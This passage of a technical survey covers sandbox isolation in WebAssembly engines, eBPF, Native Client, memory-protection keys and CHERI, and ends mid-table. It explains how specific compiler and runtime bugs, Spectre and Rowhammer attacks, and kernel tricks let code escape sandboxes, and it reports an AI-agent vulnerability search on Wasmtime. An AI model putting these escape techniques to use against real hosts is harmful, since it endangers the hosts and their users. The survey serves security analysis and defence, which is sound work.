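The cloud company Fastly runs its customers' modules side by side in one process. Fastly's *Prevent Wasm Compiler Bugs Early* explains how its compiler isolated them. Each module instance had its own region of address space, and the compiled code added the module's 32-bit address to the start of that region. A 32-bit address cannot reach past 4 GiB, so Fastly made the regions larger than that and put unmapped guard pages between them, which meant the compiled code needed no bounds checks at run time.

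Native Client used a similar layout on 64-bit x86, but its validator checked the final machine code. PNaCl, Google's later portable version of Native Client, still passed its translator's output to that validator. WebAssembly engines generally skip this check, which lets the compiler optimise more freely. Fastly acknowledges that its design assumes the compiler translates code faithfully.

Guard regions cannot protect 64-bit memories in the same way, because a 64-bit address can point anywhere in 2⁶⁴ bytes, which is more address space than any current processor offers a program. The compiler therefore has to insert code that compares each address with the size of the memory. A module is then safe only if every comparison is present and tests the address that the next instruction uses.

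### Errors in the validator, the compiler and the runtime

Paul (2024), in *CVE-2024-2887*, describes a bug that he used at the Pwn2Own contest to run his own code in Chrome and Edge. Both browsers use V8, Google's engine for JavaScript and WebAssembly. V8 numbered a module's own types from 0 and built-in types from one million upwards, so a module could define at most a million types. The validator enforced this limit when it read a group of types that refer to each other, but not when a single type followed the group. A module could therefore define one type too many. V8 would treat the extra type as a built-in one, and the validator's conclusions about which values the program held would then be wrong. The numbering was V8's own choice and not part of the WebAssembly standard, so a proof about the standard could not have revealed the mistake.

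A compiler bug can break the sandbox even when the validator works correctly. Wasmtime, a widely used engine for running WebAssembly outside browsers, normally translates modules with a compiler called Cranelift. GitLab's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023) describes a bug in how Cranelift compiled programs that shift a number left by one to three bits and use the result as an address. WebAssembly requires the result to be cut to 32 bits. Cranelift saved an instruction by having the x86 load do the shift, but the load shifts with 64 bits and keeps the extra ones.

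| Step | WebAssembly's rules | Cranelift's machine code |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the program | 0x40000000 | 0x40000000 |
| After a shift by 3 bits | 0x200000000 | 0x200000000 |
| After removing bits above the 32nd | 0 | Step missing |
| Distance from the start of the memory | 0 | 8 GiB |

Wasmtime protected only the first 6 GiB from the start of the memory by default, but the faulty loads and stores could reach about 34 GiB, where the memory of another module or of the host might lie. Native Client's larger guard regions, which allowed for this kind of multiplication, would have stopped the same access. The bug received a severity of 9.9 out of 10. According to GitLab, hosts had no reliable way to tell whether anyone had exploited it, because a stray access that hit unmapped memory looked like an ordinary trap. The developers removed the faulty translation rules.

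An earlier Cranelift bug arose because two parts of the compiler treated the upper half of a register differently. One part left out the instruction that clears the upper half after certain 32-bit operations, because those operations already fill it with zeros. Another part sometimes moved a value to the stack when registers ran short, and when it loaded the value back, it filled the upper half with copies of the value's top bit. An address of 2 GiB or more then became negative. Fastly's *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module* reports that a program could reach up to 2 GiB before the start of its memory. Fastly's engineers noticed the problem through routine monitoring in 2021, when a module from a researcher in Stockholm behaved strangely. They checked the customer modules on their service and found none built to exploit it.

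The runtime can have bugs even if the compiled code is correct. GCVE's *Invalid drop of partially-initialized instances in the pooling instance allocator* (2022) describes one in the part of Wasmtime that reuses memory for new module instances. If Wasmtime failed to set up an instance, its clean-up code released a reference to a host object even if Wasmtime had not yet stored one. The memory meant for the reference could still contain a number chosen by the previous module, which the runtime would treat as a pointer.

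RustSec's *Advisories for package 'wasmtime'* has 20 entries from 2021 to May 2025, some of them duplicates. Four titles report miscompilations, and none mentions the validator. Titles are a rough guide to causes, but these suggest that most of Wasmtime's reported problems arise outside validation, the part of WebAssembly with the best theory behind it.

### Eleven findings in three weeks

In spring 2026, Wasmtime's developers used AI language models to search for vulnerabilities. The Bytecode Alliance, which maintains Wasmtime, reported the results in *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026). People from Alliance members Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California San Diego (UCSD) took part. Shun Kashiwa of UCSD built a system of AI agents that read the source code for possible errors and then tried to confirm each one by writing a program that triggered it. The team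 mostly directed the agents at the two compilers and the parts of the runtime written in unsafe Rust, where the language's usual memory checks do not apply.

The agents found 11 security issues. A twelfth advisory published the same day came from a user who ran into a bug in ordinary use. The 12 advisories were three times as many as the project published in all of 2025.

| Where the bug was | Critical | Moderate | Low |
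|---|---|---|---|
| Winch compiler | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cranelift compiler | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Runtime | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Winch is Wasmtime's newer compiler, and hosts have to select it explicitly. Its critical bug was on ARM64. CraftedSignal's *Wasmtime Winch Compiler Aarch64 Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Winch handled memory offsets incorrectly there and could let a module reach the host's memory. Cranelift's lesser bug made a load fetch 16 bytes instead of 8 on some x86 processors. Docker's *CVE-2026-34944* notes that the module could not see the extra data.

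Three of the five runtime bugs involved text passed between modules that use different encodings. One of them, described in RustSec's *Out-of-bounds write or crash when transcoding component model strings*, could make the runtime write outside a buffer. The developers had tested this code with many random valid strings, but not many random invalid ones. The Bytecode Alliance acknowledges that testing with more invalid strings could have found all three bugs. The tests of BCF's proof checker also lacked large numbers of random invalid inputs.

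The project already had formal proofs, outside code reviews and continuous random testing on x86. It had no continuous testing of either compiler on ARM64 machines, because Google's free testing service does not offer them. Neither critical bug affected Cranelift on x86-64, the combination that production systems have used most and that developers have examined most closely.

Returns from the search diminished after the first week, and the agents found no new security issues after the second. There may have been few serious bugs left, or these models, with these prompts, may have found all they could. The agents also found minor bugs in wasmparser, the library that Wasmtime uses to read and validate modules, but none that affected security. This is only weak evidence that the validator is secure, because the team did not concentrate on it.

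### The address checked and the address used

Cranelift's critical bug involved the same shortcut as the 2023 bug, this time on ARM64. A load on these processors can shift a number and add it to a starting address in a single instruction, but only by certain amounts. Cranelift therefore has to check the shift amount before using this instruction. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) explains that Cranelift applied the wrong mask to the shift amount before this check, so it also used the instruction for shifts that did not qualify.

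This would go wrong, for example, if the mask kept only the lowest five bits of the shift amount, because a shift by 34 would then look like a shift by 2. Shifting 2³⁰ by 34 gives 2⁶⁴, which wraps around to 0 in a 64-bit register.

| Instruction | Shift | Address |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds check | 34 bits | 0 |
| Load | 2 bits | 4,294,967,296 |

The bounds check tests the correct address, which is inside the memory, so the program continues. The load then uses an address 4 GiB higher. The module is valid and the comparison is correct, yet the module reads memory it should not be able to reach.

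The bug affected only 64-bit memories. Wasmtime also avoids the faulty form when its protections against Spectre attacks, which exploit speculative execution, are on. They are on by default, according to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime*, so most hosts were unaffected. This may partly explain why the Bytecode Alliance rated the bug 9.0 and called it critical, while GitLab lists it at 7.8.

The error was in the part of Cranelift that chooses machine instructions. This part uses lowering rules, each of which allows a pattern in the compiler's internal code to be replaced by a particular sequence of machine instructions. In 2024, Alexa VanHattum and colleagues presented Crocus, a tool that turns a rule into a formula and uses a solver to look for inputs on which the pattern and the instructions give different results. They formally verified the ARM64 rules for WebAssembly 1.0's integer operations. Crocus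 also reproduced three known bugs, including the one from 2023, and found two new ones.

The faulty rule entered Cranelift later, in Wasmtime 32, and nobody had updated the formal model to include it, so the proof applied to an older compiler. When the developers added the rule to the model after the AI search, the solver flagged the same bug. Agni's proofs for the eBPF verifier had a similar problem when they became too slow for new kernel versions. The Bytecode Alliance promised to speed up work on moving the verification into Wasmtime's repository, so that it would run on every change to the rules. It also plans to require an AI search before any new feature can receive the project's highest level of support.

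### New advisories after April

Several more advisories followed. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026) announced a fix for a bug that crashed the host when it tried to allocate a very large table. *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) covers a high-severity bug that let a module empty files the host had forbidden it to change. RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* also concerns file access and has a severity of 8.8. In July, the project fixed a minor bug that mixed up type numbers in the runtime, according to OSV's *Stores can mix up type indices between engines* (2026).

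The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the developers fixed two more critical bugs in Cranelift in October 2026. Delgado's *Wasmtime Patches Two Critical Sandbox Escapes* (2026) gives both a severity of 9.9, higher than either critical bug in April. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026), one is a truncation error, in which a number too large for its storage loses its upper bits without warning while Cranelift compiles a module. The other affects only ARM64, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026) classes it as a control-flow error.

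The AI search concentrated on this compiler but missed both bugs, unless someone introduced them after April. This weakens the hopeful reading of the search's two-week plateau. The security announcements of April and May do not mention whether the promised continuous verification is running. Even if it is, it might not have prevented the truncation error, because a lowering rule can be correct for every input while the compiler miscalculates something elsewhere. The Linux JIT compiler for x86 had an error of this kind in 2021, when it miscalculated jump distances.

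### Checking the compiler's output

VeriWasm restores Native Client's final check on the machine code. Evan Johnson and colleagues at UCSD presented it in 2021 with engineers at Fastly, which put it to use. It reads the compiler's x86-64 output and tracks a few facts about each register, such as whether it holds the start of the module's memory or a number below 4 GiB. It accepts a memory access if the address is the sum of one value of each kind, because that sum must be in the module's region or the guard pages. It also checks how the code uses the stack and where its jumps and calls go.

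Johnson and colleagues proved this method sound and found no false rejections in their tests. The compiler then no longer has to be trusted to confine memory accesses, although a compiler bug can still make a module compute the wrong answer. But someone has to extend VeriWasm to recognise each new way of writing a safe access. For 64-bit memories, a checker would also have to recognise the bounds check and confirm that it tests the address the program then uses.

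Proving the lowering rules avoids this dependence on recognisable code and adds no work when a module is loaded. But the proof does not cover the rest of the compiler, so the two methods would have caught different bugs among those described above.

| Bug | Checking the machine code | Proving the lowering rules |
|---|---|---|
| Top bit copied into an address (2021) | Should reject the access | Misses the faulty move from the stack |
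| Missing removal of upper bits (2023) | Should reject the access | Crocus reproduced it |
| Wrong mask on ARM64 (2026) | Needs support for ARM64 and explicit bounds checks | Found once the model was up to date |
| Too many types in V8 (2024) | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Clean-up of a failed instance (2022) | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

### Planning for the compiler to fail

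V8's developers have added a heap sandbox, a defence meant to work even against bugs they have not found. Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025) describe it in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* and consider it the most widely deployed form of software fault isolation. Many attacks on V8 began with a logical error in its JIT compilers, and a memory-safe language such as Rust would not prevent such errors. Google therefore assumes that attackers will eventually be able to overwrite the objects that JavaScript and WebAssembly programs use, and tries to contain the damage.

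Most of these objects are in a 1 TiB region and contain no ordinary pointers. An object refers to another object in the region by storing that object's distance from the region's start as a 40-bit number, which is too small to express a distance beyond 1 TiB. It refers to something outside the region, such as compiled code, by storing a position in a table that is also outside. An attacker who overwrites either number can still reach only the region or an entry in the table.

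The weak point is V8's trusted code, which constantly reads data from the region. Bars and colleagues built a fuzzer called SbxBrk that imitates an attacker with full control of this data. It can flip bits in a value just before trusted code reads it, and then checks for damage outside the region. In ten three-day runs, SbxBrk found six bugs, while a modified version of Google's fuzzer found one of the six. A longer search brought the total to 19. Google has fixed 17, and the other two were duplicates of known bugs.

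One of them was in the code that sorts arrays. V8 read the array's length, later read its size in bytes to reserve a buffer, and then sorted the number of elements given by the first reading. The programmer had assumed that the two readings would agree, but an attacker could change the array between them so that the buffer was too small and the sort ran past its end.

Like the basic version of the 1993 design, the heap sandbox is meant to stop writes, and Google does not usually fix bugs that only let trusted code read out of bounds. The host must also trust more code than it does with the small checkers. A reader can go through RockSalt's 100 lines in an afternoon, but a mistake that breaks the heap sandbox could be in any trusted code that handles an object from the region, including every built-in JavaScript function. Paul's winning entry of 2024 combined his validator bug with a way around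 this sandbox, but it did not break Chrome's outer sandbox, which confines the whole process.

V8's safety also depends on the compiler that builds it. In one bug, trusted code stored a table position in the region and immediately reused it. An optimising compiler would probably keep the position in a register, out of the attacker's reach. Without optimisation, the program reads it back from the region, where an attacker may have changed it. Bars and colleagues compared two versions of the LLVM compiler released about six months apart and found that 2.84 percent of the lines of V8 source code that read from memory produced a different number of reads. A compiler update can therefore open or close a hole without any change to V8.

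## Can checked code still exploit the processor?

The proofs about RockSalt, LFI, WebAssembly and eBPF assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes and that a program can observe only that behavior. Rowhammer attacks violate the first assumption by changing memory that no instruction has written to. Spectre attacks violate the second, because a program can learn secrets by timing its own instructions.

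### A correct check that comes too late

Fetching a number from main memory can take a processor hundreds of times as long as adding two numbers. If a conditional jump depends on a number that hasn't arrived, the processor guesses the outcome based on the jump's past outcomes and keeps executing instructions. Engineers call this speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path. *Spectre Attacks* (2018), which introduced the attack, calls the discarded instructions "transient".

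Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) give an example from their work on V8 in *Spectre is here to stay*. A function reads one byte from an array and uses it as a position in a second array. Suppose the first array has 16 bytes, and the program has called the function many times with valid indexes, so the processor predicts that the bounds check will pass. The program then calls the function with index 1,000, where the host keeps a secret byte with the value 42.

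| Step | According to the manual | What the processor does first |
|---|---|---|
| Load the array's length | 16 | Requests it from memory |
| If the index is too large, return 0 | Returns 0 | Guesses that the index is valid |
| Read the byte at the index | Never runs | Reads the secret, 42 |
| Read that position in the second array | Never runs | Copies position 42 into the cache |

When the length arrives, the processor discards both reads, and the function correctly returns 0. But position 42 of the second array is still in the cache, a small, fast store for recently used memory. The program can work out the secret by timing a read from each position and seeing which one is fast.

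A sound checker would accept this code. After the comparison, the eBPF verifier would record that the index is between 0 and 15, which is true of every execution that the manual allows. Mcilroy and colleagues define a function R that maps each internal state of the processor to a state in the manual. If two internal states μ₁ and μ₂ differ only in what the cache holds, then R(μ₁) = R(μ₂). They are therefore the same state in any proof about the manual's states, but a program with a clock can distinguish them.

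The address masking of 1993 withstands speculation better than a bounds comparison does. Masking gives the processor no branch outcome to guess, so the masked address normally stays in the sandbox even during speculation. However, processors also guess the targets of jumps through registers. *Swivel* (2021) points out that such a guess can land in the middle of an instruction. The processor can then transiently run hidden x86 instructions that bundles keep out of ordinary execution.

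### eBPF in the first attacks

Reading kernel memory this way requires suitable instructions in the kernel, and eBPF let ordinary users add their own. In January 2018 Jann Horn, who had reported the verifier's error with constants a month earlier, published an attack that did this. An ordinary user's eBPF program obeyed all the verifier's rules and still read kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes per second.

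Horn's second attack ran inside a virtual machine and did not load an eBPF program. It made the processor jump speculatively into the host kernel's eBPF interpreter, which transiently ran instructions that no verifier had checked.

Intel and Arm then designed processors in which jumps made by user programs could no longer directly train the kernel's predictions. In March 2022 VUSec, a research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, found a way around this called Branch History Injection. These processors predict a jump's target partly from a record of recent branches, and the kernel shared this record with user programs. An attacker could run selected branches just before calling the kernel to make the kernel speculatively jump to the wrong target among those already recorded for it. VUSec used an unprivileged eBPF program to place suitable code at one of those targets, and leaked data at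 160 bytes per second.

Ubuntu's *BHI* (2022) noted that researchers had shown such attacks to be feasible only with eBPF, and that Intel recommended disabling unprivileged eBPF. Linux had just disabled it by default. VUSec supported the recommendation in *On the Effectiveness of Hardware Mitigations Against Cross-Privilege Spectre-v2 Attacks* but did not consider it sufficient, because the kernel's own code might contain usable instructions. VUSec later confirmed this by leaking 3.5 kilobytes per second without eBPF, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover First Native Spectre v2 Exploit Against Linux Kernel*.

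### What V8's engineers tried

Mcilroy and colleagues added several defences to V8 and measured them, mostly with the JavaScript benchmark Octane.

| Defence | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Index masking | Sets an index that is out of bounds to 0 by arithmetic | 10% slower |
| Poisoning | Sets load addresses to 0 on a wrongly guessed path | 19% slower |
| WebAssembly memory masking | Masks every address to the size of the memory | 10–20% slower |
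| Barriers | Makes the processor wait at every branch | 2.8 times slower |
| Retpoline | Replaces jumps through registers with a sequence that avoids their predictor | 1.52 times slower |

Index masking represents the result of the bounds check as a number, 1 for valid and 0 for invalid, and multiplies the index by it. In the example, the index 1,000 becomes 0, so the transient read gets the array's first byte.

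Poisoning extends this to type checks and other branches. One register holds 1 as long as the processor has guessed correctly. At the start of each path, the program recomputes the branch's condition and sets the register to 0 if this is the wrong path. It then multiplies every load address by the register's value. The engineers sketched a proof that, in their model of speculation and apart from address 0, a program protected this way reads only addresses it could read in ordinary execution.

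These instructions change nothing when the processor has guessed correctly, so an optimising compiler can treat them as redundant. One V8 engineer added an optimisation that accidentally removed them.

No such defence worked against a fourth kind of Spectre attack. A processor may run a load before an earlier store because it predicts that they use different addresses. If they use the same address, the load gets the old value. For example, when a program has just replaced a number with a pointer, the transient load can still get the number, and the instructions that follow can use it as an address. Any value the compiler keeps in memory might be affected. Even protecting only the compiler's temporary storage on the stack would have meant redesigning the final stages of V8's compiler, and the engineers could not have been sure of covering every case.

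They also considered making clocks less precise, but a program can repeat a small timing difference until even a coarse clock shows it. Their JavaScript attack still leaked more than 10 bytes per second with a coarse clock. They concluded that in most languages that offer a clock, an attacker can write a well-typed function that reads any address in its own process. Chrome therefore moved different websites into separate processes, which keeps each site's secrets out of the address space where another site's code runs.

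### Swivel's reply for WebAssembly

Disselkoen and colleagues were more optimistic about software defences for WebAssembly. Cloud companies run thousands of WebAssembly modules in one process because separate processes take longer to start and to switch between. Separate processes also don't fully prevent attacks. The processor identifies a branch by only part of its address, so one program's branches can train the processor's predictions for another's. An attacker might use this to make a victim in another process leak its own data.

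The Swivel compiler divides a module into linear blocks, stretches of straight-line code that execution enters and leaves only at their boundaries. Each block contains the masks for all its memory accesses, so if the processor guesses the wrong block, the masks in that block still run before the accesses they protect. Swivel also avoids the ordinary return instruction, whose predictor an attacker can manipulate, and clears the predictor for jumps through registers when control enters or leaves a sandbox.

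Conditional branches have a separate predictor that software cannot clear directly. Swivel's faster version places each sandbox at a random address, which makes it harder, but still possible, for an attacker to train the predictor to mispredict a victim's branches. The stricter version replaces conditional branches with jumps through registers, because it can clear the predictor for those jumps.

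| Protection | Slowdown on SPEC 2006 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Swivel with random placement | At most 10.3% |
| Strict Swivel | 3.3–86.1%, with a geometric mean of 47.3% |
| Barriers that stop speculation in the module | 1.8–7.3 times |
| A barrier before every load | 7.3–19.6 times |

Another strict version restores the normal predictors with the help of newer Intel features, but its mean slowdown is 96.3 percent.

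Swivel addresses only part of the V8 engineers' argument. It covers the three kinds of attack that misdirect jumps and branches, but not the one involving loads and stores, which the engineers had found impossible to stop in software. It also assumes that its compiler and runtime are correct. V8 has a harder task because it must check the many layouts and types of JavaScript objects as the program runs, while a basic WebAssembly module has a single block of memory.

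### Checking paths that never run

The Linux developers extended the verifier to analyse speculative execution. They had first added masks to array lookups in 2018, and then limits on additions to pointers. The extra instructions that Paul got past at Pwn2Own in 2020 were a Spectre defence of this kind. These defences did not protect against the processor guessing wrong twice in a row, as in the following program. Register r6 starts as a valid pointer to the stack, and r9 holds a number that the producer chose.

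| Instruction | When the manual says it runs |
|---|---|
| `if r0 != 0 goto next` | Always |
| `r6 = r9` | Only if r0 is 0 |
| `next: if r0 != 1 goto exit` | Always |
| `r1 = *(u8 *)(r6)` | Only if r0 is 1 |

No ordinary execution runs both the copy and the read, so r6 is a valid pointer whenever the read runs. If the processor guesses wrong on both tests, it runs both instructions and reads from whatever address the producer put in r9.

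Since 2021 the verifier has also followed branches that normal execution can never take, because the processor may take them speculatively. Here it follows the path from the copy to the read, finds a plain number in r6, and reports an error. It skips this analysis for processes with CAP_PERFMON, which may read kernel memory anyway. To block the attack that uses loads and stores, the developers added an eBPF instruction called `nospec`. Each JIT compiler turns it into a barrier or into nothing, depending on the processor, according to the developers' explanation relayed in Panait (2021), *bpf: Introduce BPF nospec instruction for mitigating Spectre v4*.

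Following impossible paths caused new false rejections. In *bpf: Mitigate Spectre v1 using barriers* (2025), Luis Gerhorst reports that the rule affected between 31 and 54 percent of the programs in 364 files from open-source projects. His patches use VeriFence, a method he and his colleagues published in 2024. When the verifier finds an unsafe operation on a speculative path, it now inserts a barrier before the operation and stops following that path. The processor has to finish the earlier tests before it can pass the barrier, so it detects a wrong guess before it reaches the unsafe operation.

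The barriers slow only programs that the verifier would previously have rejected. Programs for tracing and profiling took up to 62 percent longer to run than they did without any Spectre defences. The load balancer Loxilb lost 14 percent of its performance with the network protocol SCTP but showed no significant slowdown with the much more common TCP.

Mcilroy and colleagues objected in 2019 that nobody outside Intel could check what its barrier instruction, LFENCE, really does. Gerhorst still relies on the manufacturers' documentation, which for Intel, AMD, Arm and PowerPC processors now says that instructions after the barrier must wait, and on an experiment that confirmed this for Intel. The kernel's compiler for MIPS processors produces no barrier, so some programs that the verifier used to reject there may now run unprotected. Gerhorst accepted this because MIPS systems also turn off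 unprivileged eBPF by default.

Researchers at Brown University added SFI-style guards to eBPF programs that still work during speculative execution, and left out those that analysis showed to be unnecessary. In a benchmark with the load balancer Katran, the overhead was 20 percent, compared with 112 percent for the defences Linux had at the time.

### New attacks in 2025 and 2026

Putting secrets in another process protects them from the simple attack on a bounds check, but it relies on processors keeping the predictions of different programs apart. VUSec's *Training Solo* showed in 2025 that even perfect separation would not be enough, because the kernel's own branches can train the predictor to make wrong predictions in the kernel. VUSec leaked up to 17 kilobytes per second from recent Intel processors and found two hardware flaws that broke the separation itself. Intel issued microcode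 updates, which change how a processor works internally.

The kernel developers also had to protect against classic BPF programs, which ordinary users can still load through seccomp. Such a program can manipulate the processor's record of recent branches from inside the kernel. Since May 2025, Linux has cleared that record on affected Intel processors when an ordinary user's classic BPF program ends.

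*Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) describes two more Spectre attacks. Its demonstration program, Chimera, uses eBPF to leak kernel memory at 24,628 bits (about 3 kilobytes) per second. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes an attack that uses remote timers, so a cloud company can't rely on removing local clocks to stop it. It also describes an earlier attack in which WebAssembly code stole login tokens from web applications in Firefox. *dfence* (2026) proposes more selective barriers that combine hardware and software, because existing ones delay too much other work.

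### Code that changed after the check

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and refresh the charges about every 64 milliseconds. In some chips, reading one row of cells many times between refreshes can flip bits in the next row, which is called the Rowhammer effect. The reads normally have to bypass the cache, because reads served from the cache don't reach the chip.

Seaborn and Dullien (2015) used rowhammer, which flips bits in memory, to escape from Native Client on 64-bit x86. They targeted the instruction sequence that masks an address in a register before jumping to it. Flipping one bit in the last instruction can make it jump to the address in a different, unmasked register. The module can then jump to instructions hidden inside its constants.

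Seaborn and Dullien's attacking program only read its own memory, so it never broke Native Client's first rule, which forbade writing to code after loading. Because modules could also read their own code, the program could see which bits had changed and wait for a useful change. It could exploit 13 percent of the possible changes to the jump sequence.

The attack relied on CLFLUSH, an x86 instruction that removes data from the cache. Native Client's validator could not test the memory chips, but it checked a module's instructions before the module ran, so Google added CLFLUSH to the forbidden instructions. An operating system could not do the same for ordinary programs, because x86 offered no way to disable CLFLUSH.

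Seaborn and Dullien warned that ordinary memory accesses might have the same effect if they forced enough data out of the cache. Later in 2015, Daniel Gruss and colleagues did this with JavaScript. Forbidding CLFLUSH removed the easiest method, but a module could still try to change bits with ordinary loads, which no checker can reasonably forbid.

### What "proved" means after these attacks

Both attacks used behaviour that the models behind the proofs leave out, so the theorems still hold. RockSalt's theorem that a module's code never changes is true in a model where only instructions change memory. Watt's theorem about WebAssembly is true in a model without a cache. A more careful proof about the same model would not have prevented either attack.

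Researchers have since added leaks to the model by having each program produce a trace, which lists every address the program accesses and every jump it takes, including transient accesses and jumps. T(p, s) is the trace of program p when it starts in state s. A sandboxed program leaks nothing about the host through these events if T(p, s₁) = T(p, s₂) for all starting states s₁ and s₂ that have the same contents inside the sandbox.

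The function with the bounds check fails this test. If the host's secret is 42, the trace includes position 42 of the second array, and if the secret is 43, it includes position 43. With index masking, the transient read goes to the first byte of the first array in both cases, so the traces match. This condition relates two executions, unlike the older theorems, which apply to one execution at a time.

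*(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style* (2025) rewrites a program so that the processor's guesses become ordinary inputs. Existing tools that check for leaks in ordinary execution can then prove the original program safe or find a counterexample. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) combines models of different kinds of speculation, because a program can be safe against each kind alone and still leak when they occur together. *Triosecuris* (2026) presents a formally verified defence against attacks that misdirect speculative jumps.

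All these proofs depend on the trace including everything a real processor reveals. Manufacturers keep most of the relevant design secret, so researchers test processors from the outside. They run random programs from pairs of starting states that should look identical under the model, and check for differences in the cache. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025) applied this method to the boundaries between processes, virtual machines and the kernel on six x86 processors, and found four new leaks. Such tests can expose a kind of leak that the model omits, but they would not find Rowhammer, which changes the memory itself.

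## Can hardware replace the checker?

Software fault isolation began as a way to avoid slow hardware protection. According to Yedidia, a switch between two Linux processes still takes thousands of processor clock cycles. If a processor could separate two pieces of code inside one process and switch between them quickly, the host might not have to analyse the code at all. Several designs attempt this, and they differ in what they confine, how much overhead they add to each memory access and switch, how many sandboxes they allow, and which software the host must still trust.

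### Segments

On 32-bit x86, Native Client's modules didn't need to mask the addresses of loads and stores because segments confined them, but the validator still had to prevent a module from switching segments. A process could define up to 8,192 segments of its own.

64-bit mode dropped the segment limits, but processors still add a starting address for two segments, fs and gs. This helps with speed but doesn't confine a program's memory accesses.

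### Sixteen keys and a register anyone can change

Recent Intel and AMD processors have memory protection keys. The operating system gives each page of memory one of 16 keys, and a register called PKRU holds two bits for each key. One bit forbids all access to pages with that key, and the other forbids only writing. The processor checks these bits during each access without slowing it. The keys apply to reads and writes but do not restrict which instructions a program may run.

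A program changes PKRU with the instruction WRPKRU, which does not involve the kernel. This makes switching fast, but it also lets untrusted code give itself access to everything.

*ERIM* (Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Elnikety and colleagues, 2018) solves this by scanning the code. It keeps secrets, such as a web server's encryption keys, in pages that only a small trusted component may use. Before any page of code becomes executable, a scanner searches it for WRPKRU. The scanner accepts the instruction only if it comes directly before an approved entry to the trusted component, or directly before a fixed sequence that ends the program if the new permissions allow access to the secret pages. XRSTOR, another instruction that can change PKRU, needs a similar check after it.

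The scanner has to look at every byte, because x86 code can contain hidden instructions. WRPKRU consists of the bytes 0F 01 EF, which can also occur inside a constant.

| | Bytes | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 05 0F 01 EF 00 | `add eax, 0x00EF010F` |
| Hidden, from the second byte | 0F 01 EF | `wrpkru` |
| Replacement, first part | 05 00 00 EF 00 | `add eax, 0x00EF0000` |
| Replacement, second part | 05 0F 01 00 00 | `add eax, 0x0000010F` |

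The two replacement instructions add the same total without containing the forbidden bytes. A rewriting tool makes such changes before the scan. The tool has about 2,250 lines, while ERIM's whole runtime library, including the scanner, has 569. The host doesn't have to trust the tool, because the scanner examines its output. ERIM thus separates producer from checker in the same way as the 1993 design.

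Unlike Native Client, ERIM can practically search at every byte, because it looks for only two rare instructions. In 204,370 programs and libraries from five Linux distributions, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues found only 1,213 occurrences in code. The tool rewrote all 1,023 that a standard disassembler could process. Scanning took at most 6.2 microseconds per page.

A call into the trusted component and back takes 55 to 80 cycles more than an ordinary call, which is less than the 152 cycles the simplest system call takes. In the web server NGINX, protecting every session's encryption keys reduced throughput by at most 4.8 percent, although the server switched components more than a million times a second.

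Hardware and software isolation therefore suit different programs. ERIM's slowdown depends on how often the program switches. In tests with the database SQLite, the slowdown was 2.7 percent at about a million switches per second and 12.7 percent at 11 million. LFI's guards slow code by about 7 percent even when it rarely calls its host.

### Attacks through the kernel

ERIM's scanner prevents a program from opening the protected pages itself. *PKU Pitfalls* (Connor, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) showed that a program running under ERIM, or under a similar system called Hodor, could get the kernel to access those pages for it. Linux checks PKRU for most system calls that touch a program's memory, but some kernel functions ignore the keys. For example, Linux gives each process a file that mirrors the process's memory, and reading this file bypasses both page permissions and keys. That is harmless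 if the whole process has the same rights, as the kernel's designers assumed. ERIM and Hodor divide the process into parts with different rights, but the kernel has no record of this division.

Other attacks got around the scan:

- A forbidden instruction can be split between the end of one page and the start of another. Each page passes the scan, and the program then asks the kernel to place them next to each other.
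- If a page of code comes from a file, the program can change the file after the scan.
- When the kernel interrupts a program to deliver a signal, it saves the registers, including PKRU, in memory that the program can change. It later restores whatever it finds there.

A sandbox can block many of these attacks by inspecting system calls. Connor and colleagues extended ERIM to do this with ptrace, a Linux debugging feature that hands each call to a second process. *Jenny*, by Schrammel, Weiser and colleagues, reports that NGINX's throughput then fell by 60 percent.

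Schrammel and colleagues searched the documentation of Linux's system calls by hand and found more that ignore the keys, though they did not aim for a complete list. One, meant for advising the kernel about memory use, can erase another component's pages. The kernel may also write a crashed program's entire memory to a file, which the untrusted component can read after a restart. Their system, Jenny, has a monitor inside the process that filters system calls and handles signals. It adds 0 to 5 percent overhead to NGINX.

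*You Shall Not (by)Pass! Practical, Secure, and Fast PKU-based Sandboxing* (Voulimeneas, Vinck and colleagues, 2022) reports two further errors in Hodor. Hodor sets hardware breakpoints on hidden instructions instead of rewriting them, so that the program stops if it reaches one. It set these breakpoints only for the thread that loaded the code, although every thread could run it. It also left them at the old address when the program moved the code.

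On a newer version of Linux, ERIM's rewriting tool failed to remove every forbidden sequence from standard libraries such as the C library. ERIM refused to run the affected pages, which stopped even trivial programs. Its scanner therefore had the same problem with false rejections as other checkers. Cerberus, a proposed replacement, lets such pages run under supervision but does not stop the attacks that use signals.

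Vahldiek-Oberwagner, Tsai and colleagues (2024) still described ptrace as a slow way to inspect system calls and the kernel's faster filters as too limited for many policies.

### Pointers that carry their own limits

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, stores limits on memory access in the pointers themselves. Its programs access memory through these pointers, called capabilities. Each capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as reading or writing. It takes up 128 bits, twice as many as an ordinary 64-bit pointer. A separate tag bit marks it as genuine, and programs cannot write this bit directly.

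Suppose a module has a capability to read a 16-byte buffer at 0x1000, and the next byte, at 0x1010, belongs to the host. The module adds 16 to the capability's address and tries to read one byte.

| Processor's check | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tag set? | Yes | Continue |
| Does the capability permit reading? | Yes | Continue |
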